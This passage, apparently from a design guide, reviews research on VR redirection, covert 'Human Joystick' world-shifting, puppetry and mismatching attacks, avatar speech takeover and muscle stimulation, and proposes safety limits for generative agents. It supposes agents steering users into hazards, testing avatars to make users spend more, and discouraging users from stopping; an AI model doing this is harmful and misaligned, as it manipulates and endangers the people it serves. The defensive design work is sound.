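Passthrough can cause sickness because the cameras are not where the eyes are, so the room can look slightly misplaced or distorted. *Geometry Aware Passthrough Mitigates Cybersickness* (2025) reports that correcting the video for the shape of the surroundings reduces this sickness. The headset's fast display software should make this correction, not the agent.

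### How redirected walking bends a path

Real walking avoids much of this sickness because the eyes and the balance organs sense the same motion. According to Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola (2025), in *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR*, it also gives people the most compelling sense of presence and the best understanding of a virtual space. But the walls of a living room limit how far a person can walk. Redirected walking works around this limit with small mismatches between real and displayed movement, which bend the person's path, often without their noticing.

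The size of each mismatch is called a gain. Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques*, measured how large three kinds of gain could be before people detected them:

| Gain | Definition | Range people did not reliably detect | What this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Virtual distance ÷ real distance | 0.86 to 1.26 | A real walk of 5 m looks like 4.3 to 6.3 m |
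| Rotation | Virtual turn ÷ real turn | 0.67 to 1.24 | A virtual turn of 90° takes a real turn of 73° to 134° |
| Curvature | 1 ÷ radius of the real path, while the virtual path is straight | Radius of 22 m or more | The user walks along an arc and believes it is a straight line |

In each trial, participants chose between two answers, such as whether their real turn was larger or smaller than the one they saw. Guessing would make them right half the time, and the threshold is the gain at which they were right 75% of the time. A gain just inside the range is therefore hard to detect, but some people will still sometimes detect it.

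The curvature result is easier to judge as a distance. A user who walks 10 m along an arc with a radius of 22 m turns through 10 ÷ 22 = 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees. Their sideways displacement is

22 × (1 − cos 26°) ≈ 2.2 m

They also end up about 9.7 m ahead of the starting point instead of the 10 m they would expect. The sideways displacement grows roughly with the square of the distance walked, so it is much smaller over short distances. A 3 m walk across a living room ends only 20 cm to the side.

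In a small room, rotation gains can shift a user's position far more than curvature gains can, so limiting curvature alone would not prevent large shifts. If a user intends to turn 90 degrees but really turns 134, they will be more than two metres from where they think they are after walking 3 m.

Later work suggests that people also miss tighter curves. In *Revisiting Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, Grechkin, Thomas and colleagues (2016) estimated the smallest unnoticed radius at about 12 m, or about 6 m with a different method. On a 12 m arc, the 10 m walk would end about 4 m to the side. Thresholds also depend on factors including the headset's field of view, walking speed, gender, previous exposure and how quickly the gain changes, according to earlier research summarized in *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* (2025). Measuring one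 person's thresholds often takes several hours, so a consumer headset can't simply calibrate them for each user.

The experiments may also overestimate how readily people notice redirection when they are absorbed in something else, such as fleeing a ghost in a game. *Revisited Threshold Detection in Redirection Techniques* (Lutfallah, Buciunas and Kunz, 2024) points out that participants in earlier studies knew about the manipulation and performed tasks that did not absorb them. *Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, from Steinicke's group at the University of Hamburg, similarly reports that people are quite good at detecting redirection when they concentrate on it and have nothing else to do.

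Safety depends on where the user physically walks, not on whether they notice the steering. Researchers established detection thresholds mainly to preserve comfort and presence, and a gain well below them can still lead someone to a staircase.

### Whether the extra space is worth it

Redirection brings the most benefit in a large hall. According to the Hamburg group, unnoticed redirection in its basic form needs an area of about 45 by 45 m. This is consistent with the 44 m diameter of a circle with a 22 m radius. In a hall that size, a visitor could walk through a virtual city for an hour, with staff watching.

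Grechkin and colleagues describe the common redirection algorithms as very limited in tracked areas the size of a living room. At home, redirection therefore adds little walking space, and the walls and furniture are close enough that a small error could hurt someone. The user loses little if redirection is off by default there.

Some developers use gains that people can feel, which avoids the question of whether users will detect them. In *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, Tseng, Khamis and colleagues (2022) cite research suggesting that noticeable gains can reduce the space needed. They favour these gains because users then know that something is altering their movement. Noticeable gains are also more likely to cause sickness or weaken presence, so designers have to weigh openness against comfort.

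### The Human Joystick

The clearest evidence that software can move people across a room without their knowledge comes from an experiment that used no gains. In *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick*, Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy had 64 people each play one of five games in a room 3.4 m square. The participants did not know that the researchers would try to move them. Each first played at least one normal round, which showed how much of the floor they used. The researchers then slid the entire virtual world forward at one centimetre per second until it had moved 1.9 m.

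Of the 64 players, 62 did not notice the shift. Fifty-six of them followed it to the target, and the other six did not get there. Thirteen players walked into the wall at the far end and reported that, until then, they had not realised they had moved far from the starting point. The players took an average of 182 seconds to arrive, and someone following the shift perfectly would have taken between 170 and 190.

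Much of the movement came from the design of the games. In four of them, players had to stand in a particular place to reach an object or gain an advantage, and 94% ended up at the target. In the fifth, players could shoot from anywhere, and half ended up at the target. Some players shuffled forward as they turned. Others stepped out to reach for something and stepped back a little less far, but felt they had returned to the same spot. Experience with VR did not affect how long players took.

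The researchers had switched off the boundary display, which normally shows a virtual wall as players approach the real one. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when that protection fails, but doesn't measure how often players hit walls when it works. The researchers also tested only one speed. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the players were moving freely and had ample opportunity to notice.

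A generative agent could also steer a user's walking without access to the viewpoint. It could place each new clue a little further to the left, and the user would walk there of their own accord. A list of control channels is therefore incomplete if it leaves out objects as harmless decoration.

### Puppetry and mismatching

Tseng and colleagues explored what else an attacker could do with techniques like these. They held two online workshops, each with four researchers or designers, and asked participants to imagine VR in 10 to 20 years, when it could manipulate movements of the whole body without the user noticing. Participants had ten minutes to invent ways of hurting someone and produced 19 scenarios, which three of the authors analysed in nine joint sessions.

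Most of the scenarios fell into two classes. Puppetry controls how the user moves a part of their body. Mismatching exploits a difference between a virtual object and the real one it represents.

| Class | What the software does | Scenario from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Puppetry: walking | Steers the user's path | Someone exploring a virtual maze at home falls down a stairway |
| Puppetry: arm movement | Shifts where the virtual hand appears | Someone reaches for an apple and bites a hard object |
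| Mismatching: false positive | Shows an object that has no real counterpart | Someone sits on a virtual chair and lands on the floor |
| Mismatching: false negative | Hides a real object or sound | Someone jumps through an open window |
| Mismatching: swapping | Draws one thing over another | Someone punches a bystander who looks like an enemy |

Seven of the 19 scenarios used puppetry. That count does not measure how often such attacks will happen, and Tseng and colleagues do not claim that it does. The scenarios came from eight people in design and human-computer interaction, none of them security specialists, who could reasonably suggest possible attacks but were poorly placed to judge how likely they are.

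To show that the ideas were practical, the team built two applications from published techniques. One has three virtual steps and steers the user to the same real step whichever one they climb. Occasionally it stops steering, and their foot meets nothing. The other shifts the virtual controller as the user puts on a virtual cap, so that they hit their own headset. The applications show that such software is easy to write. Because of the risk of injury, the researchers did not try either one on volunteers, so it is unknown how many people would stumble.

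Mismatching can also happen without an attacker. Suppose every virtual chair in a mixed-reality room has matched a real one for weeks, and an agent then adds an armchair with no real chair behind it. The agent has created a false positive by accident, and it is more dangerous because the user has learned to trust the chairs. Forbidding the agent to generate anything that looks fit to sit or lean on, unless the headset has found a real surface of the same height there, would prevent this.

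### What emergency departments see

*Virtual reality consumer product injuries* (Cucher, Hu and colleagues, 2023) analyses national data from US emergency departments. In that data, VR injuries rose from 125 in 2017 to an estimated 1,336 in 2021. About 30% of the injuries were fractures, 18.6% were cuts and about 14% were bruises.

Sales also grew quickly, from more than 5.4 million headsets in 2019 to a projected 14 million in 2024, according to *Virtual reality users break bones, suffer cuts and bruises while playing*, so the injury counts do not show that VR became more dangerous per user. The counts also leave out people who treated themselves at home. Ryan Ribeira, an emergency physician at Stanford, estimated in The Star's *Crash, bang, ow! Virtual-reality injuries rise amid jump in popularity* (2024) that the US total had probably reached a few thousand a year. One of his patients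 had broken a hand by punching a wall. A nearby hospital group with two emergency rooms had seen no such cases.

Serious injuries do occur. *Neurological injury from virtual reality mishap* (Warner and Teo, 2021) describes a low-impact fall in VR that damaged the user's spinal cord and brain, tore the lining of an artery in the neck and injured the nerve that moves the tongue. In October 2020, a standards group set out to address possible deaths from collisions as well as severe injuries, according to a meeting log from the US product-safety regulator (CPSC, 2020).

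The national figures are evidence that ordinary VR games already hurt people who lose track of walls and furniture. An agent that frightens a user into stepping backwards adds to this hazard. The figures end in 2021, before generative agents were common, and the injury categories do not identify cases in which the software misled the user about the room.

### Limits to build in

By default, the agent should move the camera only when the user starts the movement. It can offer a ride in a boat or a lift, which begins when the user presses a button. The limiter should then play a ride that people have already tested, rather than a camera path the model has just written. It should block any motion that tilts the horizon, rocks the scene slowly, or rotates the scene while the user's head is turning. The user needs a button that stops the ride at any point, so that they don't have to shut their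 eyes and wait for it to end.

Hidden shifts of the virtual world need a limit on total distance as well as speed. The Human Joystick attack moved so slowly that a speed limit designed for rides would not have stopped it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that headsets monitor the difference between real and virtual movement. A limiter that kept the virtual world within 20 cm of its original position in the room would have stopped the Human Joystick after 20 seconds. The 20 cm limit is only a starting point for testing, because headsets also make small tracking corrections.

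Redirected walking depends on drift, so a fixed limit on drift would defeat it. Where a user has chosen redirection, the headset should take the gains from a tested library, as Tseng and colleagues also propose, and use them only to steer the user towards the middle of the cleared floor. The agent should have no influence over the gains. The user must also be able to turn redirection off at any time, although it is difficult to consent to steering that one cannot notice.

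The agent must not be able to edit the boundary of the play area. Casey and colleagues found that SteamVR, the software that ran their headsets, kept the boundary in an unprotected text file. They recommend encrypting the file and letting only the user and the service that created it open it. Their tests used software from 2017, so anyone assessing a current headset should check how it stores the boundary.

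The agent does need some idea of the available space to place objects. The headset can give it a smaller area that leaves an empty strip around the edge of the real one, as Ribeira and the headset makers advise. Anything the user might follow or reach for has to be inside that smaller area. People move away from frightening things, so something like a ghost may appear only if there is clear floor behind the user. In the ghost story, this would keep the bookcase out of reach. If a person or a pet enters the real space, the headset should warn the user and pause the scene.

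The last limit is a rule for stopping when symptoms worsen. A full SSQ is too long to use during a session, but Bimberg and colleagues suggest that one repeated question about well-being is often enough. *Do Not Immerse and Drive?* had participants rate their sickness from 0 to 10 every 30 seconds while the scene moved. Asking that often would be too disruptive in a ghost story, but asking before the start, after each ride and every five minutes would be bearable. A rise of two points could end all camera motion for the session, and a rise of four could bring back the real room and ask the user to sit down. These numbers are guesses that a designer would have to adjust with real users. Ordinary software should ask the question and apply the rule, because an agent tasked with keeping the story going has a reason to talk the user out of stopping.

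Stopping the scene does not immediately restore the user's balance. Casey and colleagues cite a study in which children had poorer balance immediately after 20 minutes in VR. Transfr, which sells VR job training, tells users in its *VR Safety Warnings* to take off the headset if their balance feels affected and rest until it returns to normal. In one trial with neck-pain patients, therapists scheduled breaks of about three minutes between tasks and extended them if anyone reported side effects. A headset can enforce a similar break by delaying the restart of the story, but it cannot stop someone from driving home, so the on-screen message should tell users to wait until they feel steady.

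## Decide when the agent may move or speak through the avatar

An avatar normally copies its user. When the user raises an arm, the virtual arm rises, and in a shared virtual space other people hear the user's voice coming from the avatar. The agent can break this link by moving the virtual arm while the real one stays still, or by making the avatar say something the user never said. In several experiments, people felt that they were walking or talking even though they were doing neither.

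### Walking while seated

Kokkinara, Kilteni and colleagues (2016), in *First Person Perspective of Seated Participants Over a Walking Virtual Body*, had 28 people sit on a stool and move only their heads. Through a headset they saw a virtual body in a wooden cabin. It then walked out towards the mountains for four minutes, and their view moved with it. Everyone did this twice, once seeing through the virtual body's eyes and once from about a metre to its side.

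After each walk, participants rated how far they agreed that their own movements had caused the virtual legs to move. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of a higher rating were about 80 times greater in the first-person view (95% range roughly 20 to 340). The estimate is imprecise, but even a 20-fold increase would be large. For one group, the view also swayed as it would on a real walk. This reduced the sense of agency, so a more realistic animation doesn't always make a takeover more convincing.

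Towards the end, the virtual body climbed a hill. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, increased by 0.59 microsiemens in the first-person view and by 0.29 in the view from the side. The difference in heart rate was less clear (p = 0.06), and neither breathing nor reported effort differed between the views. The evidence for the illusion therefore comes mainly from the questionnaire.

Kokkinara and colleagues suspect that walking is a special case, because whenever people have looked down and seen their legs walking, they really were walking. They expect the illusion to fail for less automatic actions unless something first puts the intention into the person's mind. In an earlier experiment they cite, people saw someone else's arms in a mirror where their own should have been. They felt some authorship of the arms' movements if they had heard each instruction beforehand. An agent that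 controls a story can easily supply such a cue. In the ghost story, a voice could whisper "try the handle" a second before the avatar's hand reaches for the door.

### Words the user never said

Banakou and Slater first reported an illusion of speech in 2014 and followed it up in *Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking* (2017). In the 2014 experiment, the virtual body copied some participants' movements and moved independently of the others. After several minutes it unexpectedly spoke, in a voice pitched higher than theirs. Participants whose avatar had copied them felt more strongly that they had been speaking. When they later said words aloud, their pitch had risen by 15 hertz on average, compared with 0.07 hertz in the other group.

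In the 2017 experiment, 36 people sat still and watched a virtual ball bounce on the avatar's hands and abdomen while vibrators tapped their own, either in time with the ball or at random. The avatar then spoke nine Spanish words, such as "casa" (house) and "sopa" (soup), 14 times each. Both groups felt that the body was theirs and that they were saying the words, but this time the pitch of their later speech did not move towards the avatar's. Banakou and Slater conclude that the conditions that make a body feel like one's own can also make its speech feel like one's own. The change in later speech seems to occur only if people have actually controlled the body's movements beforehand.

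They compare the illusion to reasoning: "This is my body, it is talking, therefore I must be talking." The illusion depends on having no evidence to the contrary. The participants were silent and motionless, so they had no speech or movement of their own to compare with the avatar's. Users may therefore be most likely to mistake the agent's actions for their own when they are doing nothing themselves.

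Participants rated a feeling, and the questionnaire did not ask whether they believed they had really spoken. Participants also agreed more that the voice was a modified version of their own than that it was simply theirs. A list of nouns contains no opinions, so neither experiment shows that people would adopt an argument because their avatar had made it.

An altered voice can also pass as the user's own while they are talking. *Rubber voice illusion exposed neural correlates of voice perception and vocal adaptation* describes an illusion in which people speak while hearing a stranger's voice say the same thing at the same moment. They come to hear it as a modified version of their own voice. Whether the body fits the voice seems to matter. Banakou and Slater describe an experiment in which adults heard their own speech altered to sound like a child's. Those with a child's virtual body later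 shifted their natural pitch towards the altered voice, while those with an adult body shifted away from it.

### When the user follows the avatar

A user's real body can also follow a moving avatar. Gonzalez Franco, Cohn and colleagues (2020) named this tendency in *The Self-Avatar Follower Effect in Virtual Reality*. Their participants reached forward with the right arm while the software displaced the virtual arm by up to 30 degrees, and they moved the real arm towards the virtual one without being told to.

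In *Unintentional synchronization with self-avatar for upper- and lower-body movements*, Boban, Strauss and colleagues (2023) tested an avatar that moved entirely independently of the user. They asked 22 people to raise their arms alternately, or to step on the spot, for 20 seconds. In half the trials the avatar, a wooden mannequin, played back a recording that began with the opposite arm or leg. Participants began moving in time with the recording in 47% of leg trials and 38% of arm trials, and 20 of the 22 did so at least once. Five of those 20 later denied that anything had influenced their movements. The percentages may be too high, because the researchers counted even a very weak correlation between the two movements as synchronization. Someone who moved at a different pace from the recording could have met that criterion by chance.

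People also follow the avatar when they are unsure what to do next. Boban, Boulic and Herbelin (*In case of doubt, one follows one's self*) had 27 people repeat sequences of arm and leg movements that were two movements longer than each person could reliably remember. In half the trials, the avatar stopped copying them near the end and performed the last two movements in the wrong order. Participants made the same error, fully or in part, in 51% of those trials, compared with 26% of trials in which the avatar copied them faithfully. Among trials with no earlier mistake, the rates were 28% and 14%.

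These participants noticed the takeover. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their control of the avatar at 0.18 when it acted on its own and 0.88 when it copied them. Twenty of the 27 said they had at some point followed the avatar even though they wanted to move differently, and one explained, "I was not sure so I followed him". The experiment had no condition in which a separate character made the same wrong movement, so any visible hint may have produced part of the effect.

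People sometimes move against the avatar's displacement instead of following it. In *Resisting the Avatar* (2026), 24 people did this when they reached with an arm or a leg and had no visible target. They apparently mistook the displacement for their own error and corrected it. A designer who lets the agent displace a limb therefore can't be sure which way the real limb will move, and has to keep both directions clear of lamps, walls and hot drinks.

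### ProxyMe and the rewritten answer

*Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes ProxyMe, a VR prototype in which a language model rewrites what the user says and the avatar speaks the result. A virtual character asks a question and the user answers aloud. Software transcribes the answer, a small language model edits it according to a preset instruction, and a speech model reads out the new version. The voice is either a clone of the user's or a neutral synthetic one, which the paper calls robotic.

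The planned experiment has three kinds of edit. If the user says "I'll try my best", a repetition uses the same words, an enhancement might be "I will perform to the utmost of my abilities", and a countered conclusion reverses the answer, as in "I believe I'm doing pretty well already".

So far, Zhang and colleagues have built the software and measured its delay. Over 200 runs, it took about 11.6 seconds to respond, including 7.5 seconds to produce the voice. They plan to have each participant try both voices with all three kinds of edit and then rate agency and authorship, but they report no results. It is therefore unknown whether people accept ProxyMe's sentences as their own, or whether a cloned voice makes them more likely to.

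The earlier experiments suggest that the present version of ProxyMe would produce a fairly weak illusion. It shows the avatar from outside, and Kokkinara and colleagues found that participants felt much less agency from that view. According to *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment*, users who actually control a body feel similar agency from either view, so the outside view may reduce agency mainly when the model takes over. The long delay also gives users time to notice that their own answer has ended and another has begun. But Zhang and colleagues intend to shorten the delay, so it isn't a reliable safeguard.

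Users could also become confused about authorship later. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people treated AI suggestions as their own and misremembered AI-written material as theirs. A user who felt no authorship at the time might still remember the enhanced answer as their own a week later. The countered conclusion carries the most obvious risk, because listeners hear the agent defend, in the user's voice, a position the user may reject. The user might also come to accept that position.

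### How much an avatar's appearance changes behaviour

An agent that can redesign the avatar may influence the user without moving it. People tend to behave in line with their avatar's characteristics, which psychologists call the Proteus effect. Hamagashira and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with a heroic avatar later behaved more helpfully than people with a villainous one. *Conversations between self and self as Sigmund Freud* lists related findings, including that adults in a child's virtual body overestimated the size of objects, and that light-skinned people moved much more while drumming in a dark-skinned, casually dressed body than in a light-skinned, formally dressed one.

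The effect is fairly consistent but small to medium in size. Across 46 experiments that assigned avatars at random, the pooled effect size was between 0.22 and 0.26, depending on which studies were included. An effect of this size is far too small to predict what any one user will do.

The effect can also depend on whether people customised their avatar. In *Investigating the Impact of Customized Avatars and the Proteus Effect* (Kocur, Kloss and colleagues, 2025), participants held weights in VR. Athletic avatars lowered their heart rate, but only if they had customised the avatar. Customised avatars also made the exercise feel easier. Similarly, *CyberSelf* (2026) cites studies in which people felt more embodied when the avatar shared their appearance, voice and identity. Experiments that give everyone a ready-made avatar may therefore underestimate the effect on people who design their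 own.

Less is known about the effects of months of use. Jacquemin, Gräf and Shayan (2025), in *The Proteus Effect*, call for research on the long-term psychological and social consequences. An agent could also try one body after another, which these experiments did not do, and keep whichever makes the user bolder or more willing to spend. A small average effect gives little reassurance, because the agent would be searching for the bodies with larger effects. The simplest protection is to let the agent suggest changes to the avatar's appearance but let only the user make them.

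### Three ways to share the avatar

Designs for shared control differ in how much the user contributes. The software may complete a movement that the user has started, take over the avatar while the user is present, or act through it while the user is away.

| | Completing a movement | Taking over | Acting while the user is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A user with a tremor reaches for a virtual cup, and the software steadies the hand | The avatar's hands demonstrate a surgical stitch | The avatar attends a meeting and answers questions |
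| Sense of agency | Probably high if the help is small and arrives in time | Low if the user is trying to do something else, but possibly high if they are still | None at the time, with possible confusion later about who said what |
| Responsibility | The user for the goal, the developer for a wrong guess about it | Whoever chose the movement, such as the developer or an instructor | The user for the task they delegated, the developer for keeping the agent within it |
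| What other people need to know | Nothing, if the software only steadies the movement | That the software is in control, for as long as it is | That the user is absent, before the conversation starts |

The entries assign responsibility according to who chose the goal, regardless of how the movement felt. If responsibility depended on the feeling of authorship, a developer could shift blame onto users by making the takeover more convincing. Zhang and colleagues point out that users may also disown an unwelcome result by saying "It wasn't me!", but that this does little to settle responsibility once AI-written speech is part of everyday life. In a shared space, an agent that controls the avatar's arms could also touch or crowd other people, who would experience it as an assault by the user.

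Help is harder to tell from takeover in speech than in movement. One use Zhang and colleagues imagine for ProxyMe is public speaking, where the software would remove hesitations and adjust the tone but keep the meaning. This is help, much like steadying a user's hand. Adding a reason the user did not give is a different kind of act, even if the user would have agreed with it, because listeners will take it as evidence of what the user thinks. A workable rule is that software may change delivery without asking, but needs the user's approval of the exact words before it changes content.

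Disclosure can force disabled users to reveal their disability. If a coloured outline appears whenever the software steadies a hand, everyone in the room learns about the tremor. People don't normally have to announce that they are wearing glasses, and it is hard to see why steadying a hand should be different. Disclosure becomes necessary when the software chooses what to do or say, because it could then mislead others about the user's intentions.

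### Where takeover helps

People who can't make a movement themselves have the most to gain from an avatar that makes it for them. Kokkinara and colleagues describe two studies in which people with paraplegia and nerve pain saw a mirror image of their own upper body joined to a film of walking legs. Their pain decreased, although they did not rate the illusion of walking very highly, so a useful treatment may not require a strong sense of agency.

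Two studies with full virtual bodies support this. In *Repeated Exposure to Illusory Sense of Body Ownership and Agency*, older people stayed still during repeated sessions while they watched their virtual body walk, slowly and fast. Their executive functioning, which is used for planning and switching between tasks, improved. *Neuroendocrine Response and State Anxiety Due to Psychosocial Stress Decrease* reports a randomised trial in which hormonal stress responses and anxiety fell after training with a moving virtual body. The benefit appeared when participants had the body as their own, but not when they saw it as someone else's. The first group felt clear ownership of the body, but their sense of agency was "feebler".

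Participants kept still in both studies, so the avatar's movement did not interfere with anything they were trying to do. The results are a good argument for short therapeutic takeovers that use a known movement, but much weaker support for letting a model invent movements during a game or conversation.

Boban and colleagues propose that, in training for surgery or rehabilitation exercises, an avatar could show a possible movement and return control once the user follows. Their experiment tested only wrong movements, so it shows that people copy the avatar but not how much they would learn from correct movements. They also cite a 2023 study by Delahaye, Blanke and colleagues in which avatars corrected users' mistakes without the users noticing. This might be harmful for trainee surgeons, who may overestimate their skill if they never see their mistakes. The software should at least show them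 the uncorrected movement afterwards.

The point at which an assisted action stops feeling like the user's own depends on the task. People tolerate small differences between their movement and the avatar's, but large or sudden ones usually break the sense of agency. Timing also matters. In the wooden-hand experiment by Abdulkarim and colleagues, a half-second delay removed the sense of agency. Which movement the avatar makes may matter less than one would expect. Kokkinara and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants kept some sense of agency when a robotic hand moved a different finger from the one they moved.

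These results come from different tasks, so they don't establish a single limit on assistance. A developer could find the limit for a particular task by increasing the assistance in small steps and asking users after each trial whether the movement felt like their own. For a user who cannot speak or reach without help, a low rating may be acceptable, because it matters more whether the avatar did what they intended.

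### Checks before release

A designer should first ask whether the agent needs to move or speak through the avatar. The ghost story works well if the door opens by itself, so its agent should have no access to the avatar's limbs or voice. A product that does need access should meet three requirements.

The first is visible marking. Whenever the agent chooses a movement, the affected limb should have an outline that both the user and other people can see. Speech should also have an audible cue, because listeners may be looking elsewhere. The limiter should add these marks so that the agent cannot leave them out. To test the marks, developers can ask people in a shared scene to press a button whenever they think the software is controlling an avatar, then count the takeovers those people miss.

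The second is an action log. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems track whether speech and actions came from the user or the AI. For movement, the log should record the tracked position of the real limb, the displayed position of the virtual one, and which component set the difference between them. For speech, it should record the user's original words beside those the avatar spoke. This is sensitive data about a person's voice and body, so it should stay on the device by default, in line with ProxyMe's goal of local processing. Testers can also use the log to test users' memory, by showing them a mixture of sentences a day after the session and asking which ones they said themselves.

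Third, users should be able to take back control immediately. Speaking should silence the avatar's artificial voice, and moving against the avatar should end the takeover. Moving along with the avatar should not count as agreement, because the follower effect can make users move that way without deciding to cooperate. Users with limited movement need another way to end the takeover, such as a switch or gaze command they have tested beforehand.

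When control returns to the user, the avatar's arm may be far from the real one. In their experiment with movement sequences, Boban and colleagues blended the live and recorded movements over half a second, and started the blend only when the participant was standing in a neutral pose. A user can interrupt in any pose, so the blend may have to cover a larger distance. During the blend, the user sees their hand in the wrong place and could knock their real hand against something. Developers should therefore measure how long the return takes, from the user's first contrary movement until the virtual hand matches the real one. The measurements should include interruptions at the most awkward point of every movement the agent can make.

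## Decide when the agent may move the physical body

With electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), an agent can move the user's real arm as well as the virtual one. A wrong guess about what the user wants could put their hand on a hot stove. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of publications on EMS in human-computer interaction at about 150, and describes the systems in them as limited to movements that programmers wrote in advance. The paper's own system generates the movements while the user waits.

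### How a current moves a limb

A stimulator sends short pulses of current between electrodes placed over a muscle. Each pulse changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby nerve fibres, and if the change is large enough, the fibres fire and the muscle contracts. The main settings are the amplitude of each pulse, its width in microseconds and the number of pulses per second.

Amplitude and width work together. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Electrical Stimulation Haptic Feedback in Human-Computer Interaction*, give a model in which the smallest amplitude that fires a nerve is

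A = A₀ / (1 − e^(−*aT*))

Here *T* is the pulse width, A₀ is the smallest amplitude that fires the nerve when the pulse is very long, and *a* depends on the nerve. Firing the nerve takes 1.58 times A₀ when *T* equals 1/*a*, but only 1.16 times A₀ when the pulse is twice as wide. A pulse of 1.3 times A₀ would therefore fire the nerve at the second width but not at the first. A limiter has to cap both amplitude and width, because an agent that controls the width can cause an unexpected contraction even when the amplitude is capped.

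Narrow pulses also tend to hurt less. The nerves that carry pain are generally thin, and thin nerves fire less easily than thick ones, but this difference shrinks as the pulses get wider.

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) moves a hand only crudely, because many muscles lie too deep for the current to reach and the force is often too weak to finish a task. Ho and colleagues therefore use it to suggest a gesture, while the user aims the movement and supplies most of the strength.

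### Calibrating the current to a person

Calibration finds a setting for each muscle that moves the joint without pain. A setting that works for one person can cause uneven or excessive contractions in another whose muscle mass, body fat or past injuries differ (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026). *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* describes automatic calibration as still in its infancy, so someone usually has to adjust each channel by hand.

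Teslasuit's *Safety note* for its full-body EMS suit warns that sensations can strengthen or weaken between sessions as the skin's electrical properties change, and that even a well-calibrated suit can cause moderate discomfort. Fear makes people sweat, which also changes the skin, so a setting chosen while sitting calmly may feel different during a ghost story.

A stored maximum allows about the same stimulation throughout a session if the stimulator holds the current constant. With a constant-voltage stimulator, the current rises and falls with the condition of the skin and electrodes. For both types, the calibrated maximums belong in the limiter, where the agent cannot change them.

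### Injuries and people who should not use EMS

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received reports of shocks, burns, bruising, skin irritation and pain from some muscle stimulators. According to the FDA's *Electronic Muscle Stimulators*, a few devices also interfered with pacemakers or defibrillators, and some injuries required hospital treatment.

A less obvious danger is rhabdomyolysis, in which damaged muscle releases its contents into the blood and can harm the kidneys. *Electromyostimulation-Induced Rhabdomyolysis* (Mallek, Kechida and Jellad, 2025) describes a healthy 36-year-old man who had one 25-minute session of whole-body EMS. Three days later, a routine blood test showed 19,534 units per litre of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle and normally stays in the low hundreds. He had no pain or weakness, and his levels returned to normal after six days.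 In an earlier case, a 19-year-old footballer's level reached 240,000 units per litre, and he went into intensive care.

These training sessions worked large muscles hard, and moving a finger for a few seconds loads the muscles much less. But the editorial *Whole-Body Electromyostimulation* points out that the body's usual protections against overexertion do not work during EMS, and that even local stimulation can cause severe muscle breakdown. Since the man in the case report felt nothing wrong, a designer cannot rely on users to complain in time. The limiter should track the total stimulation each muscle receives and set a lower ceiling for the first session, when most of the reported harm occurred.

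Some people should not use EMS at all. *Revised contraindications for the use of non-medical WB-electromyostimulation* (von Stengel, Fröhlich et al., 2024) sets out the German consensus for commercial whole-body training. The consensus rules out, among others, people who are pregnant or have a pacemaker, an irregular heartbeat, hardened arteries, epilepsy or another neurological disease. The 2024 revision moved diabetes and cancer to a less strict category, partly because Germany now requires training for the staff who run the sessions.

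Teslasuit is stricter in several respects. It excludes anyone under 18 or over 65, people taking antidepressants or antihistamines, and people who fear contact with electricity. It limits sessions to an hour, advises against daily use and requires another person to supervise. Anyone with an implanted device must stay five metres from an active suit, so a headset user could endanger a relative with an implant who walks into the room.

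These rules exclude many of the people who could benefit most, such as someone who cannot move a hand after a stroke. They should receive EMS as part of treatment supervised by a doctor, which a general-purpose agent at home cannot replace.

### From a spoken request to a contraction

In one demonstration by Ho and colleagues, a traveller in Germany cannot work out how to open a window that tilts inwards from the top. She wears glasses with a camera and microphone, and a Teslasuit that tracks her pose and stimulates her muscles.

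1. **Request.** She says "EMS", the wake-up word, and asks for help opening the window for ventilation.
2. **Context.** A multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, receives her words, the camera image and her location. It writes a short tutorial for this kind of window.
3. **Movements.** A second call to the model turns the tutorial into body movements, using a description of her current pose such as "palm up".
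4. **Stimulation.** A third call matches each movement to entries in a list of movements that EMS can produce.
5. **Limits.** Ordinary rules, with no language model, compare each instruction with a table of joint limits and with the present angle of the joint. They block impossible movements or share them between joints. A 45-degree turn of the wrist might become 14 degrees at the wrist and 31 at the elbow.
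6. **Confirmation.** The system reads out which parts of the body it will move and waits for her to say "EMS, continue".
7. **Current.** Her fingers close on the handle, her wrist and shoulder turn it upwards, and her elbow bends to pull. After each movement, the system takes a photo and selects the next step. It can repeat a step up to five times.

The fifth step is a limiter like the one the ghost story needs for its vest. Unlike the display limiter Arya, which could only make output less intrusive, these rules can add movement at a joint that wasn't in the model's instruction. If a correction moves the user's elbow and there is a lamp beside it, that creates a new hazard. A more cautious limiter would reject the instruction and return it to the model.

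Joint limits also protect only the joints. Turning the wrist 40 degrees is well within a healthy person's range, but it could spill the water if the hand is holding a full kettle.

### How much each part contributes

Ho and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see how its instructions for 12 tasks changed. Three of the researchers first wrote the shortest set of instructions they thought each task needed, and tested these on their own bodies. The distance between a generated set and theirs is the total number of points for the edits needed to turn one into the other. A missing movement adds 6 points and an unnecessary one adds 1. The wrong side of the body, the wrong joint and an impossible angle each add 2.

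| Version | Average weighted distance | With every edit counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 10 |
| Without body pose | 24.6 | 11 |
| Without image, location or a specific request | 28.4 | 12 |
| Without joint limits and related knowledge | 30.8 | 13 |
| Language model with a list of valid movements | 45.6 | 19 |

The full system was closest to the experts under both scoring methods, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. It made about a third as many errors as the plain language model by the weighted score and about half as many by the simple count. Removing any single part added only one to three edits. Each version produced only one set of instructions per task, so chance could explain some of those smaller differences.

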